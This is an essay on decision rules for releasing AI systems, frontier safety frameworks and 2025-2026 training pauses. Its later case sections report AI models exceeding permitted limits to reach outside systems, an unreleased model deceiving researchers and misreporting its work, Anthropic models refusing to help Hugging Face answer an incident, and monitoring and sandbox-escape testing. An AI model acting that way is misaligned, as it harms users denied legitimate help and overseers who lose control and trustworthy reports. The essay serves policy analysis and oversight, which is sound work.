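If the developer's minimum is zero, the plan is acceptable in 11 of the 12 scenarios. It fails only when the risk is high and the test is weak. At a risk of 2%, the plan would be acceptable even if the test caught nothing, although immediate release would then be better. At 10%, the plan fails if the test catches fewer than about 59% of dangerous systems.

The developer now knows to investigate how well its test works. It could build models with known dangers and see how many the test catches. If the test performs badly and the risk still looks high, the developer could add safeguards or withhold the system. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the 2003 report that set out the method, recommends adaptive strategies of this kind, which change as people learn more. Lempert and his colleagues have said that the method shows decision-makers the main trade-offs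 but does not determine the best strategy.

### Who chooses the range

A developer that wants to release its system can choose a range of probabilities that permits release. Under maxmin expected utility, lowering the top of the range from 10% to 0.5% changes the answer from waiting to releasing immediately. Robust rules therefore don't protect against wishful thinking, and neither does expected value, since the developer could get the same result by lowering its estimate. The advantage of robust rules is that outsiders can see which probabilities the developer ruled out and ask why. The climate survey acknowledges that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

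A very wide range creates the opposite problem. If the developer rules out no level of risk, maxmin expected utility gives the same answer as maximin, and the developer never releases anything. Stricter rules can leave it with no permissible choice. Suppose it will choose an option only if that option is best at every risk from 0.5% to 10%. Waiting falls short of the best option by less than two points at the bottom of the range, and the other options fall short elsewhere, so none qualifies.

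The usual reply is that people seldom know so little. Ellsberg notes that even someone facing an unfamiliar urn can rule out many possible mixtures, and that drawing a few balls rules out more. Gardiner's requirement that a feared outcome be realistic has a similar purpose. But someone still has to decide what is realistic, and the developer may face a danger that nobody has imagined. The RAND researchers accept that nobody can list every relevant factor beforehand and encourage users to add new scenarios as they learn.

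### Refusing free information

People who dislike ambiguity can also have reason to refuse free information. Ellsberg's other example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A person using maxmin expected utility would rather bet on "black or yellow", which has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, than on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one-third.

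Now suppose someone draws a ball and offers to tell the person, before they bet, whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the person has to choose between red and black. There may be no black balls, so the cautious choice is red. The person planned to bet on "black or yellow" but would switch to red after hearing that the ball was not yellow.

Someone who foresees this has a reason to refuse the offer, because accepting the information would leave them with the bet that wins on red or yellow, which they consider worse. A person who maximizes expected value never has a reason to refuse free information, because they can always ignore it.

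The person could avoid the problem by sticking to the original plan, but would then have to make a choice that looks wrong at the time. The developer in the worked example doesn't face this conflict. If the initial risk is between 0.5% and 10%, a flagged system has a 7% to 64% chance of being dangerous, and a system that passes has a 0.1% to 2.3% chance. The break-even probability after three months is about 4.5%, which falls between these ranges, so the developer will want to follow its plan whatever the test shows. The conflict arises in the urn case because different mixtures are worst for different bets, while in the worked example a higher risk is worse for both immediate release and waiting.

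### Averaging over the uncertainty

Some defenders of expected value think robust rules are unnecessary. The philosopher John Broome advises climate policymakers to make their best guesses about probabilities and "stick with expected value theory". Savage argued that anyone who can say how plausible each probability is already has a single probability, the average. If every risk from 0.5% to 10% is equally plausible, the average is 5.25%. Immediate release is then worth about −10 points and waiting about +65, so the developer should wait, as it should under maxmin expected utility.

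The two approaches give different answers when the range is wider. If it runs from 0.5% to 30%, the average is about 15%, and waiting is still worth about 15 points. But at a risk of 30%, waiting is worth −57 points, so under maxmin expected utility the developer should never release. Averaging seems more reasonable here if the developer has some reason to think 30% is unlikely, because maxmin ignores that reason.

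The worry about relying on a best guess, Mogensen and Thorstad explain, is that the best plan under that guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. For example, a developer whose best guess of the risk was 0.5% would release immediately to gain less than two points. If the risk were really 10%, the developer would do 151 points worse than by waiting. But averaging the estimates largely meets this objection. If the developer gives the 10% estimate even 2% of the weight, and the 0.5% estimate the rest, the average is high enough to make waiting better.

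Choosing the weights is the harder problem. A developer with too little evidence to choose one probability may also have too little to say exactly how plausible each one is. It doesn't need precise weights if every reasonable set leads to the same choice, and in this example nearly all of them do. If reasonable sets lead to different choices, the developer has to either pick one or use a rule that doesn't need weights.

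### Whether deep uncertainty justifies "good enough"

Robust satisficing may depend on hidden probabilities too. When the developer reports that its plan is acceptable in 11 of 12 scenarios, it treats the scenarios much as if they were equally likely. Adding ten more scenarios with high risks and weak tests would make the plan look far less robust, even though the system had not changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for cases in which people compare probability estimates. Perhaps no single estimate is correct, and the evidence supports only the range as a whole. The share of the range in which a plan is acceptable would then not be the probability that it is acceptable. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. They find counting scenarios harder to defend, because exactly one scenario will come true.

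If a developer chooses the option that is best under the most estimates, the choice can depend on how the options are divided. Suppose waiting is best under 60% of the estimates and immediate release under 40%. If the developer divides waiting into two nearly identical plans, each might be best under 30%, and immediate release would win. Elections have the same problem when similar candidates split the vote. Satisficing, which means looking for an acceptable option instead, avoids this problem because both waiting plans can be acceptable under the same estimates.

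This works only if the minimum is fixed. Robust decision making usually measures regret, which compares each plan with the best one available, so adding a new plan can make an old one unacceptable. RAND's researchers prefer regret because leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterward. Mogensen and Thorstad favor a fixed minimum, particularly for catastrophes. If warming made the planet uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

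Their defense of satisficing is tentative. Other voting methods avoid some of the same problems without setting a minimum, and similar decision rules might work better. The method is also too new to have a record of good long-term results. Deep uncertainty gives a developer good reason to prefer a plan that works across many estimates, but it does not show that the developer should settle for a good-enough plan when a better one is equally robust.

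### What the rules recommend in the worked example

Most of the rules favor waiting for the test, but they depend on different inputs. Except where the table lists other values, the developer's estimate of the risk is 2%, and rules that need a range use 0.5% to 10%.

| Rule | Recommendation | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, comparing only release now with never | Release now | The size of the loss relative to the gain |
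| Option value | Wait | Whether the test result could change the choice |
| Weak precaution, as in the Rio Declaration | Wait | The cost of the test |
| Strong precaution with a 1% limit | Wait for one pass | The limit; if it is zero, never release |
| Gardiner's limited maximin | Does not apply if the 2% is reliable; otherwise may favor never releasing | How much the world gives up without the system |
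| Triple weight on disaster | Wait | The extra weight |
| Steel's method with a 0.5% target | Wait, or release now with safeguards if they cost less | The target |
| Sunstein's irreversible harm principle | Wait | How much future choice a release closes off |
| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Wait, add safeguards or both | The size of the worst loss |
| Maximin | Never release | Whether a disaster is possible at all |
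| Minimax regret over outcomes | Never release | The largest loss compared with the largest gain given up |
| Maxmin expected utility | Wait | The top of the range |
| Hurwicz weighting over the range | Wait, unless the worst case gets less than about 1.1% of the weight | The weight on the worst case |
| Ellsberg's weighting | Wait | The top of the range |
| Robust satisficing | Wait, for any minimum from just above 0 to about +87 | The minimum acceptable result |
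| Robust decision making | Wait, and check how much the test catches | Which scenarios the developer includes |

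## What companies' safety frameworks require before going ahead

A developer that has picked one of these rules must still decide who will run the test, what result counts as bad and who can stop the launch. Leading companies do this in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

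The three developers discussed most in this field each have a safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from April 2025.

### How a framework turns a rule into a procedure

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows the usual steps:

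1. The company sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, compared with the tools they had in 2021.
2. Staff test the model. OpenAI starts with automated tests whose warning scores it has fixed beforehand, and can add slower work such as laboratory studies.
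3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users and protecting the weights from theft. It then checks how well they work.
4. A person or group inside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

Under this procedure, a company doesn't have to estimate the chance of disaster for every model it builds. Many models are too weak to help anyone make a weapon, and the company can stop once its tests show this.

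OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that would cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy by any feasible means.

### Whether danger must be shown or ruled out

Two developers can get the same test result and make opposite decisions, depending on whether they require evidence of danger to delay a system or evidence of safety to release it. A developer that delays only systems that are probably dangerous would release the system in the worked example even if the test flagged it, because a flagged system has only about a 25% chance of being dangerous. Under a *rule-out standard*, a developer treats a system as dangerous until evidence shows that it is not. With a 1% limit on that chance, the system in the worked example counts as dangerous until it passes the test.

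Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard for capabilities in October 2024. It had relied on tests specified in advance, but because these might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, it instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold.

By contrast, OpenAI's framework is worded so that if a model stays below the warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI compensates by making the tests demanding. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as the least a determined user could get out of it.

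In practice, OpenAI has gone further than this wording requires. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model and tightened security without waiting for further tests to settle the question.

Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that has reached none of the thresholds in its framework. For one danger, a model that can hide its actions and understand its own situation, the threshold applies once Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

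### Early warnings and safety buffers

Google sets *alert thresholds* below its most serious capability levels, because a threshold is of little use if the company discovers months later that a model has crossed it. The alerts should come early enough that no model reaches those levels before the next full assessment.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and can gain up to 15 points between full assessments. The company should set the alert at 85, or at 80 if the test can understate the true score by 5 points. Models that score between 80 and 100 will then require extra work although they are not yet dangerous. But if the company acts on the alert, it can build safeguards before it needs them, instead of having to choose later between a long halt and an unprotected release.

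After an alert, Google DeepMind may decide that the model is still far from the dangerous level and move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the test proved too sensitive, but a company in a hurry could also move the threshold to avoid a delay. Google has not published a size for the buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, so outsiders would have trouble telling why the threshold was moved.

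Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic removed the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

### How much protection is enough

Once a model reaches a threshold, all three companies base the decision to go ahead on whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group must be confident that they do. Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". For its most serious levels, it also wants a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its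 model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

Each phrase leaves out how sure the company must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, criticizes OpenAI for this, arguing that a rule without a stated level of assurance is not much of a commitment.

The worked example shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose the test flags the system, putting its risk at about 25%, and the developer can add safeguards that reduce the value of a safe system by 3 points. Assume too that if the safeguards prevent a system from causing a disaster, it is as useful as a safe one. Releasing the system is then better than withholding it only if the safeguards prevent at least 82% of disasters. If they prevent 80%, release is worth −11 points.

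The 82% figure assumes a loss of 2,000 points. A company that counted only its own losses, 200 points, would need no safeguards, while one that counted the losses of future generations, 2,000,000 points, would need safeguards that prevent 99.98% of disasters. All three companies could sincerely report that they had sufficiently minimized the risk.

Google comes closest to admitting that it weighs safety against other goals. It wants its safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, which amounts to comparing expected values without calculating them.

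### Anthropic's path from fixed levels to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy set out a series of *AI Safety Levels*, each with its own list of controls. A model could not move up a level until the company had put the next level's controls in place. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a strongly precautionary decision rule that limited risk without weighing benefits, but it did not define the acceptable level of risk.

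Anthropic found it hard to keep its list of required controls fixed. In October 2024 it replaced many specific controls with a description of what they should achieve. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that attackers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. It eventually concluded that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid".

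Version 3.0, in February 2026, rebuilt the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause alone. In its place Anthropic now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. The report has to set out:

- which catastrophic threats the company considered, and how it chose them;
- the evidence about what each model can do and how it tends to behave;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
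- the risk that remains from each threat, and overall;
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and if so why;
- any safeguards that changed since the last report, and any safety goals the company missed.

Anthropic's new policy requires it to state the remaining risk in absolute terms, so it cannot leave out a serious danger merely because other companies' models pose it too. Anthropic must also judge whether the benefits justify that risk, which brings the policy close to an expected value rule. It may now find a high risk, explain why it is worth taking, and go ahead, whereas the old policy required it to stop if a risk was above the acceptable level.

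In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund say they at first disliked the new version of the policy, mainly because it made the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. They also point out that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic used to have to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and that it no longer promises to do so.

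They ended up more favorable. One reason Anthropic gave for the change is that crossing a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to notice when it had crossed one. A company that can report a high risk without having to shut down may report it more honestly. That is a gain if the reports influence decisions, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would draw as much attention as a pause.

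A report that met all these requirements could still recommend the wrong choice. In the worked example, the developer could truthfully report that the expected benefit of immediate release outweighs the expected loss, even though waiting for the test would be better. The policy calls for an assessment of whether the benefits justify the risk, but does not explicitly call for a comparison with a short delay. Adding that comparison would take little effort and would account for the option value of waiting.

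The reports are also weaker because they come out on a set schedule rather than with each release. However, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

### Training and internal use

The frameworks govern release more strictly than they govern continuation.

| Company | Further training | Use inside the company | Release |
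|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports explain why development continues | A public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Risk reports, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Security controls at the High level; full safeguards at the Critical level | Safeguards against a misbehaving model for large-scale use, if it is High in cybersecurity | Safeguards from the High level upward |
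| Google DeepMind | Adequate protection of the weights | Safeguards for high-risk uses of models that reach its levels for AI research or misalignment | Safeguards at every level it defines |

Anthropic's 30-day period starts when it recognizes the added risk. Staff may already be using the model by then, so the analysis may come too late to inform the decision to start using it, though it can still inform the decision to continue. Anthropic reviews such decisions in hindsight in its next risk report.

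OpenAI has the strictest rule for training. Its framework rates a model High if it makes known dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates dangers with no precedent. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, whatever the model's benefits. This is strong precaution, but OpenAI also expected to rewrite the framework before any model reached that level. It was still planning a revision in August 2026, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time.

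Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody predicted, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. If OpenAI adopts this as a binding rule, it will need positive evidence of safety to continue training, not just an absence of warning signs.

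### Who judges the evidence

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that an earlier version of its framework named three internal councils.

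Under all three frameworks, the final decision belongs to people whose company would gain from going ahead. Outsiders can criticize the evidence, but none of the frameworks lets them block a release.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial stake in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their own comments, including any disagreement. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

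That threshold has moved several times. In February 2026 it was set at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, it would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Progress at a steady pace doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic concedes that the idea is hard to define. Each revision may be reasonable, but together they show that a company can change what triggers outside scrutiny of its own work.

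OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company considers it warranted and when it is "available and feasible". Google may involve outsiders "where appropriate". In November 2026 OpenAI went beyond what its framework requires with a pilot in which four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises to evaluate its models and safeguards (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

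### Why the frameworks give almost no numbers

The three frameworks contain figures for the size of a disaster and for reporting schedules, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Google defines its critical level for biological and similar weapons partly by "additional expected harm at severe scale", which implies a probability without stating one. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published numerical limits, such as that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests. That figure measures how a model behaves in a test, and two models with the same score could have very different chances of causing a disaster.

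To turn a test score into a probability of disaster, a company would have to guess how many people will attempt an attack, how many will get past the safeguards, and how many of those will succeed. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A numerical risk limit would also be awkward to publish. A company that published a limit of 0.5% would be telling the public that it accepts a one-in-200 chance of mass death, and any later estimate above the limit would be evidence against it in court. This probably explains some of the lack of published limits, though no company gives it as a reason.

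Researchers sometimes describe what counts as "safe enough" without saying how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, uses the phrase interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk.

### Arguments over numerical risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should state how much risk is too much. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but they don't measure the resulting harm, which is what people care about. Without a common measure of risk, a company might unknowingly tolerate a far larger chance of mass death from hacking than from an engineered epidemic. A published limit also separates the scientific question of how large a risk is from the moral question of whether to accept it.

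"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that a company choose a limit on risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide each release directly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company will not let a model raise the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points, and expects 1,000 people a year to try to start one with the model's help. The model breaks the limit if it gives each of them more than a one-in-a-million chance of success, so testers should look for skills in the model that would give a novice such a chance. If the model gave each person a one-in-100,000 chance, the safeguards would have to stop nine attempts in ten.

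The main objection to this calculation is that nobody knows whether 1,000 people would try. The tolerable chance per person would be 100 times higher if 10 people tried, and 100 times lower if 100,000 did. A company eager to launch could choose an estimate that justified launching.

Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have accident records. In America and Europe, any failure that would bring down an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. When regulators derived this figure, serious accidents had been occurring about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100.

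Nuclear regulators have fewer accidents to learn from and rely more on models. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should raise nearby residents' risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%. It also uses a working target of less than one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 years. The comparison is rough because many of those reactors were older designs outside American control, but it suggests that even a mature industry can do worse than its targets.

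AI developers have less information to work with than either industry. They would also need to decide what the limit applies to. An airline can count flight hours, but if each AI model has its own limit, small risks can add up across models, which is the problem Stefánsson describes.

A numerical limit can be useful even when the risk estimate is uncertain. If the risk of the system in the worked example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3% after it passes the test, a 1% limit does not settle whether to release it. But a 1% limit, unlike a standard such as "sufficiently minimized", helps the developer work out what further evidence to look for and lets outsiders see which estimate the decision depends on. For now, numbers are therefore more useful for designing thresholds and exposing assumptions than for deciding automatically whether to release a system.

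### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly turned the frameworks into legal duties without setting a limit on acceptable risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they use outside assessors. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it lets each company decide what probability of one is acceptable.

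New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a decision rule. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed because following the code is a recognized way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They must define their criteria in advance, include a safety margin for errors in testing, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions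 such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code therefore applies to continuing with a model as well as releasing it, but its effect on internal use depends on how companies interpret it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers all the relevant models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they escape oversight.

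## Delays and pauses in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, postponed or withheld several models that they could have released or trained sooner. Neither announced that it was following a particular decision rule. Which rule each company came closest to following is therefore a judgment, based on what it held back, what it did in the meantime and why it went ahead.

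### Claude Opus 4 and an open-weight model, 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic believed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safe enough to sell, but it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help in making biological or chemical weapons. Earlier models had done badly enough in tests for Anthropic to rule this out. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

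Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22 without announcing a delay, but with the stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for more dangerous models. These included filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary and said it might remove them if further study showed that the model did not need them. In practice, this was a rule-out standard, since doubt alone was enough to trigger protection. It also resembles Steel's method, because adding safeguards lost far less of the model's benefit than withholding it would have.

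OpenAI faced a less reversible choice that summer about an open-weight model it had postponed twice. Before publishing the weights on August 5, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy fell short of its High threshold. The case resembles the worked example because the delay was short, the test could have changed the decision, and nobody could undo the release.

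### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic believed that this ability could greatly help people who defend computer systems but would also help attackers. It therefore offered access only to a few dozen organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

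Anthropic set no end date and continued to restrict later models in the same series. On September 1 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but reserved Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organizations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

The option value argument fits this decision best, because Anthropic can widen access at any time but cannot undo an attacker's discovery of a flaw. The restriction also differs from an ordinary staged release because the first users repair the software that attackers would target, which makes a later release safer.

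This kind of caution puts defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the July incident, so Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead.

### OpenAI's summer training pause, July and August 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models or agents exceeded their permitted limits and gained or sought access to outside systems, including Hugging Face's in July.

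Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

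OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

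During this time, OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its research computers and the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

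The large run restarted once OpenAI judged that its new requirements were in place. The pause fits the idea of option value, because the company acted on bad news and could resume the work later. In a retrospective test, OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its customers had therefore been using models under stronger safeguards than its own researchers had. METR had warned of this weakness in policies that focus on release.

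### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had rated its previous models High, but not Critical, for hacking ability. On August 6, after several days of testing, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

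Over the following weeks, OpenAI tested Astra further and strengthened its safeguards. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts found that Astra could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

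OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The confirmation did not prolong the delay, because OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to security professionals through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

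OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. The delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date. The decision resembles strong precaution with an unstated limit, because the company had to satisfy itself that the safeguards were good enough.

### OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again around September 25. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

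News reports differ on what triggered the pause. The Associated Press story published by KQED links it to a review of how OpenAI's agents had behaved on government websites over the summer. A later Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), links it to a research model that gained limited internet access in September.

While training was stopped, OpenAI barred internet access for the training of its leading models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed training on October 1, about six days after stopping, and announced this on October 23.

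The stated condition for resuming puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as strong precaution does. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October 22 neither organization had verified the fixes.

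### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement, September to November 2026

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent than its predecessor, but worse at staying within the scope of its task and at reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

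Gangwar called this a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers waited only 50 days for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17. In the meantime, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI also gave the replacement to outside testers before launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received the model on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The model had already refused them all with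 its full safeguards on, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection.

OpenAI had objected to GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, and it did not wait for a less powerful model. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical dangers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

This is the clearest example of option value, because a bad test result stopped a planned launch. It also involves the possibility of repair, which the worked example leaves out by treating a flagged system as worth 0 forever. Suppose the developer could replace each flagged system after another three months with a version as safe as the systems that pass, and that a safe release would then be worth 90 points. Waiting for the test would be worth about 86 points instead of 80. A developer that expects to be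 able to repair a bad model has more reason to test it and less to lose from a false alarm.

### Anthropic's next model, November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November. He still believed that Anthropic could build AI safely, and said the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he had become convinced that the industry needed to slow down.

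He said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rumors had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought the claims overblown or mistaken (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The rumors are poor evidence of an undisclosed incident or concern, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that there was none.

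Anthropic planned to use the time to better protect its model weights and to improve *alignment*, the work of making models behave as people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

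METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in late 2025.

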